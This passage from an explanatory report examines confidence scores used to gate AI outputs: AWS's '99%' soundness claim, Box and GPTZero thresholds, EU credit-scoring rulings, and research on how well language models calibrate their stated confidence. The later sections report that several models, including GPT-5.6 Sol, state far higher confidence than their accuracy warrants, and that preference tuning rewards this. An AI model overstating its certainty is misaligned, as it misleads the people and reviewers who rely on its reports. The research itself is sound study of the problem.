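The confidence score applies to the translation, not to whether the rules are correct. Suppose the model that reads the leave policy misses the 12-month condition and writes a rule that every full-time employee is eligible. An employee with three months' service asks whether they can take leave, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. All three models translate the exchange perfectly, so the confidence score is 1 and the wrong answer is marked VALID at any threshold.

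The check also assumes the premises are true, so an employee who is wrong about their start date can get a VALID answer that doesn't apply to them. It covers only what the policy's variables represent. AWS gives the example of a student who cites a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may pass. AWS has separate tools for checking the rules, including a report that scores how faithfully they represent the source document, but confidenceThreshold doesn't use those scores.

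Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, either, since three models that read the same vague description can make the same mistake. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for AI agents, found that translations into one widely used logic were grammatically correct more than 90% of the time but had the right meaning only 44% to 86% of the time, depending on how the system handled ambiguity. AWS uses a different logic, but the survey's warning that a sound checker working on the wrong formula "provides false assurance" applies to any system that translates language into logic.

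### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the launch of Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025 but didn't explain how the 99% figure was measured. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In November, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of AWS's paper, which reports more than 99% "soundness". This is probably the same claim, though the launch posts don't define "accuracy".

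Soundness here is 1 minus the share of all decisions, including decisions not to approve, that were wrong approvals. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. About a third of the answers were not valid, mostly because the researchers had altered them. The test used automatically extracted rules that nobody had corrected. For comparison, the researchers asked three language models to judge the answers without formal logic.

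| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong, as a share of approvals | Valid answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| AWS, a single translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |

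With the default threshold, the service approved 15% of the valid answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions it got right, was 42.4%. A program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises soundness, so they also report the share of valid answers approved. They prefer soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. That is a reasonable concern, but "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a poor description of the result, because the service missed 85% of the correct responses.

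Requiring three translations to agree reduced the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the models' mistakes were independent and the rules were right, almost none would have remained, so some of the ten probably come from shared misreadings or wrong rules. Raising the threshold can't fix these because it is already at its maximum.

Whether the gate saves money depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. At the expense company's prices of $5 for a review and $200 for an error, the 179 approvals would save $895 in reviews but let through errors costing $2,000. Those figures are for a chatbot that gets a third of its answers wrong, which is a high error rate. If only 5% were wrong and the check caught the same share of them, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong, and the gate would save far more in reviews than it lost to errors.

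Correcting the rules also helps. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy and tested them on 62 examples. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About two-thirds of the examples were not held out from the correction work, so the improvement may partly come from fitting the rules to the test.

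No independent measurement of the 99% figure appears to exist, and outsiders can't repeat AWS's test because its examples are not public. *The Secret to Achieving 99% Accuracy in Generative AI* (YOU, 2025), an engineer's walkthrough, repeats the claim and tries out the features but doesn't measure accuracy. In *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer wrote rules for a fictional company that insures people against zombies and vampires, and ran the same few questions twice. An answer about a client with 51 zombies came back VALID the first time and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS the second, although the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" in one and "held" in the other). A handful of questions can't establish an error rate, but the trial shows that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee consistent results.

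### Suggested numbers and tuned categories

Box stores and manages documents for businesses, and its Box Extract service reads values such as dates and amounts from files. The service gives each value a score based on how consistent several language-model responses are. Unlike AWS, Box calibrates the score to approximate the probability that the value is correct.

Box suggests minimal review for scores of 0.90 and above, light review from 0.70 to 0.89, and manual review below that. It calls these numbers a starting point and recommends that customers validate them on their own types of document. Customers need to do this because, under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.90 suits a company whose errors cost ten times as much as a review, while in the expense example they cost 40 times as much. Each score also applies to a single value, so if an invoice has ten values that each score 0.90, and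 their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 35%.

GPTZero classifies a document as human, AI or mixed, and adds a confidence category of high, medium or low. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* explains that the company tuned the categories so that at high confidence, 99.1% of human articles are classified as human and 98.4% of AI articles as AI.

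A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is to be AI-written. As with face matches, that depends on how common AI-written essays are. If 5% of the essays in the high category are AI-written, and every misclassified human essay is classified as AI, then about 15% of the flagged essays were written by innocent students. GPTZero can't adjust for this without knowing how common cheating is in a particular class. Its stated figures also omit the share of documents that reach the high category, so a school can't use them to work out how many essays it would still have to judge itself.

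Customers can also apply their own cut-offs, because GPTZero returns a probability for each class and explains how to use it. For example, a customer can treat a document as human unless the probability of "AI" or "mixed" is at least 80%. GPTZero discourages schools from making the detector more sensitive, since missing an AI-written essay is better than accusing an honest student. So a provider can know something about the consequences of errors, at least when they are similar for many of its customers.

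### The user's case and the provider's

The argument for letting users set the threshold is that the harm from an error depends on how they use the output. Two Box customers may extract invoice dates with the same model, but no single threshold suits both if one is sorting an archive and the other is paying suppliers.

Providers have better evidence about the scores than their customers do. To be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted cases is below 1%, a company has to check about 300 of them and find no errors. A small customer may never label that many, whereas a provider can test on thousands. A provider also knows how the scoring works, while a customer who doesn't may waste time choosing between 0.8 and 0.9 on the AWS dial. But the provider tests on its own documents, and the error rate may be quite different on a customer's handwritten receipts.

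Categories make this evidence easy to use, and their meaning can stay the same when the model changes. If an update makes scores run higher, a customer's threshold of 0.9 becomes more lenient without warning, but the provider can adjust the boundary of "high" to keep the error rate where it was. However, a category hides the spread of scores inside it, so a customer who sees only "high" can't separate the doubtful cases from the easy ones. The customer also can't easily tell whether the provider has moved the boundary.

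Even when users can set the threshold themselves, they often keep the provider's default. Evidence about confidence thresholds is scarce, but there is some about other software settings. Jared Spool, a usability researcher, collected the settings of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed any (*Do users change their settings?*, 2011). Automatic saving was off by default, and users assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for this. Spool learned that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder and nobody had told him the right values. A bank's compliance department is presumably more careful than a typical Word user, but it could easily make the same assumption about a default threshold like 0.90.

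In a hybrid design, the user would choose a tolerable error rate, such as 1% of accepted cases, and the provider would find the threshold that achieves it. Some methods can do this with a statistical guarantee. The provider would need labelled cases from the user's own documents, and the user would still control only the average error rate. If the score is a calibrated probability, as Box intends, the user could instead enter the costs of an error and of a review, and the software could calculate the threshold from them.

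Even without such a tool, a provider could publish the coverage and error rate at each threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory did for police face matching. An and colleagues' results amount to two rows in a table of these figures, and they are far more useful to a customer than "up to 99%".

### When the score is the decision

European law has had to settle the related question of which firm makes a decision when one supplies a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells it to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

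Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated the score.

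The bank's freedom to choose its own cut-off didn't relieve SCHUFA of responsibility, because the test is how heavily the bank relies on the score in practice. A supplier therefore can't be sure of avoiding responsibility by letting its customers set the threshold, and a bank can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The ruling doesn't ban such scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards such as the right to contest them.

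In a later case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her right to know.

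It is uncertain how far this reaches beyond credit. A university that failed every student whose essay GPTZero flagged with high confidence would be relying on a supplier's score much as the bank did. But SCHUFA keeps its own files on people and scores them for its own business, and a supplier that only processes documents on a customer's instructions is in a different legal position. AWS's confidence score is even less like SCHUFA's, because it measures agreement about what a sentence means, not anything about the employee who asked for leave.

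## Asking a language model how sure it is

AWS and Box build their confidence scores from the agreement between several language-model outputs. A company that builds its own gate around a general language model can do the same, ask the model to state a number, or use the probabilities that the model computed for the words it wrote. These methods often give different scores for the same verdict, and since 2022 researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about which to trust.

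### Three kinds of score for one verdict

Suppose the expense policy allows $60 a head for dinner, and an employee claims $186 for a dinner for three. The program asks the model whether the claim is within policy, and the model correctly answers, "Outside policy, because the dinner cost $62 a head." The program could get any of the following scores for this verdict (the figures are invented).

| Score | How the program gets it | Value |
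|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The prompt also asks for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right, and the model writes "95" | 0.95 |
| Probability of the answer | The program reads the probability the model gave to "Outside" as its first word | 0.92 |
| Probability of the whole output | It multiplies the probabilities of all 12 words and symbols | 0.18 |
| Length-adjusted probability | It takes the twelfth root of that product | 0.87 |
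| Probability of "True" | It shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" | 0.84 |
| Agreement confidence | It asks the question ten times, and eight answers are "outside policy" | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.9, a gate that used the verbalised confidence or the probability of "Outside" would accept the verdict, and a gate that used any of the other scores would escalate it.

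A language model writes one token (a word, symbol or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Verbalised confidence, such as the "95", is more text and does not use these probabilities directly. Any model can therefore supply it, with almost no extra computation.

Token-probability confidence depends on which tokens the program counts. The whole output scores only 0.18 because that figure includes choices of wording, such as "because" over "since", that have nothing to do with the policy. Taking the twelfth root corrects for length but not for wording. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability. A false sentence can also have a high probability if every word fits the words before it, as in "Chocolate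 milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

When the answer is one of a few fixed labels, counting only the answer avoids most of this. The "True" method turns any other answer into a choice between two labels. But all of these scores require token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Agreement confidence can be calculated from the answers alone. However, ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and the program has to determine whether two answers mean the same thing, which is easy for a short answer like "outside policy" but harder for a paragraph.

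### The first results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. Most had only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

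The format mattered a lot. Lettered options let the model answer with a single token, so the probability of one answer isn't split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

They also had the models judge their own answers as true or false. The probability the models gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one also helped. For the question of who was the third US president, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, then ask whether Monroe is right.

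In a third experiment, researchers trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, before it saw any answer. When the model was trained on trivia alone, its predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence as a number. GPT-3 answered about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions of varying difficulty, and the researchers labelled each answer with the share of similar questions that GPT-3 got right. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and on multiplication and division. On the questions with several right answers, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for the probability it assigned to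 the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, stated confidence was off by 19 points and token probability by 9, while giving every answer the same confidence score would have been off by only 8.5. The training therefore transferred much better to questions with several right answers than to multiplication and division.

Commercial assistants also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after this stage on multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the probability of each option closely matched how often that option was right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own model after preference tuning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. There, temperature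 scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, which suggests that tuning had mainly made the probabilities too extreme and left their order intact.

GPT-4's probabilities were still much more accurate than GPT-3.5's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

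If post-training damages the probabilities, perhaps the model can state a better number in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on trivia, science exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) for GPT-4:

| | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
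| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

For the last row, the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most likely one. Stated confidence also had a lower ECE for most of the other models they tested, but not for Claude 1 on the science questions (0.265 with one guess, against 0.216).

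Tian and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with agreement confidence. The paper describes the result as verbalised confidence beating the model's "conditional probabilities", which sounds like token probabilities. Many commercial models did not reveal those, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples.

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after asking models for their confidence on eight sets of questions, including maths, law and ethics. The average ECE was 0.18 for GPT-4, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.52 for GPT-3. Most stated scores were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, replacing its stated confidence with the agreement among five sampled answers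 raised the average area from 0.56 to 0.73, and the area on school maths problems from 0.55 to 0.93.

### Why these results are compatible

A company that read these papers in 2023 might have drawn four conclusions, each partly true: language models are well calibrated, post-training makes their calibration worse, asking a model to state its confidence as a number corrects this, and the stated number is nearly useless.

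The good results before post-training are for token probabilities on questions with lettered options. Tian and colleagues showed that, after post-training, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement, but its calibration could still be poor. GPT-4's ECE of 0.350 on misconceptions is worse than all eight of its results in the study by Xiong and colleagues, where the highest was 0.31.

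ECE also depends heavily on how often the model is right. A model that states about 0.95 for everything has an ECE of roughly 0.95 minus its accuracy, so it will look well calibrated on easy trivia and badly calibrated on hard maths. In an extreme case reported by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but a gate could not have used its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones because, as in the expense example, the score never varied.

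The two studies' results on agreement confidence seem to conflict, probably partly because they used different types of question. When a model works through a sum, it can make mistakes at different points in different samples, so its wrong answers vary and agreement is low. But a model that has absorbed a popular misconception will probably repeat it in every sample, which makes agreement high. That would explain why agreement did so well on school maths and so badly on misconceptions, although neither study tested this.

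### How the prompt changes the score

The comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities can come out either way, even with the same questions and answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each answer, they kept the stated confidence and the grading fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

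The token probabilities ranked the answers poorly when that text was only the question, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. When the text was the prompt that had produced the answer, the average rose to 0.76, above stated confidence, and the area increased in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, which method scored better changed, by a margin too large to be explained by chance.

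The average token score also rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 both times, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the original prompt. So a threshold of 0.7 that works well in one setting could send nearly every case to review in the other. Kim and Kang also found that recalibration fitted in one setting didn't carry over.

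Most of the change came from the wording of the instructions. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the model's reply made little difference, but telling the model to give only a short guess made a large one. This may be because the model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer has a low probability however sure the model is of the fact. A company with a gate should therefore choose the threshold using the exact prompt that it will run in practice, and check it again after any edit.

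In their other experiment, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model state only its confidence, as someone might when using a language model to check somebody else's answers. Correct answers scored only 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong ones. The correct answer scored higher in about a third of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the standard form scored 0.114 higher than an equally correct alternative, a larger gap than the one between correct and wrong answers.

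These were mostly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they gave short answers without reasoning first. The prompt had the same effect on token scores in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang didn't test any commercial models.

### Too few different scores

Verbalised confidence tends to take very few values, like the AWS score with its three models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. They saw the same pattern on four datasets and with a second model.

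If a model's confidence scores for expense claims clustered like this, a finance department with time to review a quarter of the claims might find no threshold that selected a quarter of them. Recalibration wouldn't help, because every claim scored at 95% would get the same new score.

Bunching also affects research on which score is best. A common test plots accuracy against the share of cases rejected, starting with the least confident. Eight values produce only a handful of points, which the researcher must join. Joining them with straight lines includes results at thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepped line, which avoids this. They found that the choice of line alone could move agreement confidence from best to worst among the methods they compared.

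To break up the bunches, they combine verbalised confidence with token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it also assigns some probability to other numbers it could have written. If it assigns 0.6 to 95, 0.3 to 90 and 0.1 to 85, the confidence score becomes the weighted average, 92.5. Another claim that also gets a "95" will usually have a slightly different average. This separated the bunched scores and gave the best results of the methods they tested, 2.3 points above verbalised confidence alone on the area under the accuracy curve. The method needs token probabilities but no extra calls to the model.

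Where those aren't available, a company can try a different prompt. According to Kim and Kang, Dai and Wang (2026) show in *Rescaling confidence* that the response scale affects stated confidence, so 80 out of 100 and 4 out of 5 may not be interchangeable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested redesigned prompts on GPT, Claude and Gemini models judging whether a text was faithful to its source. The new prompts spread the scores out more and lowered the calibration error on every model.

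### How recent models do

Recent commercial models state their confidence far more accurately than those of 2023, though not consistently. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared a range of the recent models on the same questions. The last column below gives the Brier score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
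|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

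The top three models clearly beat the constant, so their scores contain information about which answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than the constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Newer models generally had lower errors than older ones, but Flash-Lite, a recent model, was an exception. A human tester had the lowest ECE.

A model with a low average calibration error can still be poorly calibrated at high confidence, where a gate's threshold is usually set. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The average calibration error was 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. But among answers with the highest confidence rating, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. A gate that accepted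 only these answers could have relied on GPT-5.2's ratings but not on Gemini's, although the two models had the same average error. The paper describes such a gate as unsafe for most of the models tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, did worse in another test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how well models research and answer questions, found that Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. In one condition, Sol's 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. If expense verdicts followed the same pattern, most would pass a threshold of 0.975, with errors costing an average of about $34 per verdict, compared with $5 for a review. The result shows that a 2026 model can still be overconfident in much the same way as GPT-3.5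 was, but one model and about a hundred answers aren't evidence that calibration is getting worse in general.

### Why the scores run high

Models seem to have better information about their own errors than their stated numbers convey. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internals of several models and found that a representation of confidence forms while the model is producing its answer, before any request for a rating. When asked for a rating, the model mostly retrieves this representation rather than computing a new one. The representation also contains information that the token probabilities lack. This fits the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, in which a classifier trained on a model's internal state separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did. Some step between the internal signal and the written number loses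 information and raises the stated confidence.

Preference tuning is the best-tested explanation for overconfidence, at least in token probabilities and agreement. In pre-training, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, but preference tuning rewards the preferred answer. If an answer is right 70% of the time, pre-training pushes its probability towards 0.7, while preference tuning can push it towards 1.

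*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration in three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The confidence score was how often sampled answers shared a meaning. The original and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because all three are versions of the same model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the training methods it compared.

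The damage seems largely repairable. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the probabilities of post-trained models using a pre-trained model as the standard, without labelled answers. ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.07 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.05 for a small Llama model trained with DPO.

Post-training does not seem to worsen calibration in every case. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the ECE and improved the ranking of answers at every model size and with all three scoring methods. Developers post-train models in different ways, so some methods may improve calibration. The comparison may also have favoured the post-trained models, because the prompt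 asked for a confidence statement and models without post-training are poor at following instructions.

When a language model states its confidence as a number, the most likely cause of overconfidence is the reward model used in preference tuning. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its ratings to train the language model. According to the summary in *Confidence as Control* (Li, Zhou and colleagues), *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models give higher ratings to responses that express excessive confidence. Training on those ratings encourages a language model to write "95" whether or not its answer is right. Leng and colleagues developed two ways to correct the bias, one in training the reward model and one in calculating the reward. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train directly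 for accurate confidence.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people write about confidence, since multiples of five between 80% and 100% are common in human text. This could well explain the rounding, but they didn't test it, and the similarity between the models' numbers and people's is weak evidence that one came from the other.

Models are also somewhat biased towards their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that a chat model is more confident in an answer it gave than in the same answer attributed to the user. In Kim and Kang's tests, which didn't indicate who had written the answer, a model's own wrong answer scored only 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, which is too small a difference to explain most of the overconfidence.

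A bigger problem may be that the model rates one answer without considering the alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models generate plausible alternatives to their own answers and rate each one separately. The alternatives often got high confidence too, even though they contradicted the original answer. Their method uses these ratings to scale down the original score. A simple version divides the original score by the sum of all the ratings. If a model gives 0.95 to "outside policy" and, when asked separately, 0.55 to "within policy", the first score becomes 0.95/1.50, or about 0.63. The full method gives less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't really conflict with the answer.

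Tian and colleagues' four-guess prompt works on the same principle, which may be why it helped GPT-4 on questions about science and misconceptions.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, may get some of this benefit without a special prompt. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that these models' stated confidence becomes more accurate as they reason, which doesn't happen in ordinary models. They then removed different parts of the reasoning and found that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed most to the improvement. Ordinary models improved similarly when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

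*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that reasoning can have the opposite effect on agreement confidence, breaking the calibration of sampled answers. That calibration seems to depend on the model having a settled spread of possible answers before it starts writing. A company that turns on a model's reasoning mode should therefore choose its threshold again, whichever score it uses.

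## Three tests of confidence scores as gates

Most studies of stated confidence judge a score by its ECE or by how well it ranks answers. But a company building a gate needs to know how many verdicts the gate can accept while keeping at least 95% of the accepted ones correct. To find out, a tester lowers the threshold as far as that target allows and counts the verdicts that pass. This measure is called coverage at a target accuracy.

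In the expense example, the matched score has 80% coverage at a 95% accuracy target. The constant score has zero coverage, because accepting all the claims gives only 90% accuracy. The inflated score also has 80% coverage, because the tester picks the threshold from observed results, so it doesn't matter that the scores are too high. Coverage at a target is therefore a good way to compare scores, but using it to run a gate has the same weakness as any target rule. At the expense company's prices, accepting that 80% cost more than reviewing everything.

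### A score trained on the model's internal state

Alves and Vermeersch measured coverage for eight confidence scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a public dataset in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. Gemma got 81% of them right.

Their best score came from a small classifier, or head, attached to the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In this model the list has 2,304 numbers. The head reads the final layer's list at the last token of the answer, which is the only position that can draw on the whole passage, question and answer. After putting the numbers on a common scale (z₁ to z₂₃₀₄), it gives each one a weight, adds them up with a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

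score = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₃₀₄z₂₃₀₄)).

The head learned its weights from about 75,000 automatically graded answers, while Gemma stayed unchanged. Fitting the head took less than two minutes once the hidden states were available.

Companies that use a closed model can't see its hidden states, so Alves and Vermeersch also trained three classifiers that used only the text of the passage, question and answer. The other four scores needed no training on graded answers: the length-adjusted token probability of the answer, the model's verbalised confidence, a probability that Gemma gave when judging the answer in a separate call, and the output of Laya, an open typed decision model.

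| Score | ECE | Resolution | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

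The three scores with the lowest ECE also have the lowest coverage at 95%, and the Brier decomposition shows why. For a model that is right 81% of the time, the uncertainty term is 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.15, which is also the resolution of a score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The head reaches about 42% of that maximum, the judge 19% and verbalised confidence 8%. Verbalised confidence has a reliability error of only 0.006, so recalibration can correct almost nothing. The error is that low because the score stays close to the model's overall accuracy, much as the constant score does.

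Verbalised confidence also took only eight different values across the 10,705 answers, and the judge's score took 13. Even the answers with the highest verbalised confidence were less than 90% correct, so no threshold on it could meet any of the targets. The approximately 50 answers with the judge's highest score were very accurate, but accuracy at the next score down was below 90%.

More values alone don't solve the problem. Laya's scores cover a continuous range and match its accuracy closely, yet it accepts almost nothing at 95%. Resolution doesn't fully predict coverage either. Token probability has four-fifths of the head's resolution but only a quarter of its coverage at 95%, because resolution averages over all the answers, while coverage at a strict target depends on how many wrong answers get the highest scores.

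At the 95% target, the head accepts 621 of every 1,000 answers, and about 31 of those are wrong. Of the 379 answers left for reviewers, 43% are wrong, so the reviewers' time is well used. With the random forest, only 24% of the answers left for reviewers are wrong, hardly more than the 19% they would find by picking answers at random.

The head reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of only 0.53 because its scores were too low. They were low because the training had given extra weight to wrong answers and the grader had accepted fewer phrasings in the training questions than in the test questions. A company that read the score as a probability and set the threshold at 0.95 would have sent many good answers to review. Platt scaling corrects this. After it, every method in the comparison had an ECE of 0.02 or less, and the methods differed mainly in resolution.

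Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, which could make the results look better than they should. As a check, they split the answers into ten parts, chose the threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. The head's average coverage at 95% was 61.9%, almost unchanged. But with a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, one of the text-only classifiers reached only 94.2% on the held-out parts, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

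Even the head would lose money at the expense company's costs. At the 97% target, it accepts 382 answers in 1,000, which would save $1,910 in reviews but let through errors costing about $2,290. If an error cost ten times as much as a review instead of 40 times, those errors would cost about $570, and the head would save money overall.

The comparison has limits besides the model's small size. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test answers. The other 164 came from questions about common misconceptions. On those, the head had an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, but the sample is too small to show which is better. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement confidence because of its cost. Both work for Egen AI, a consultancy that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

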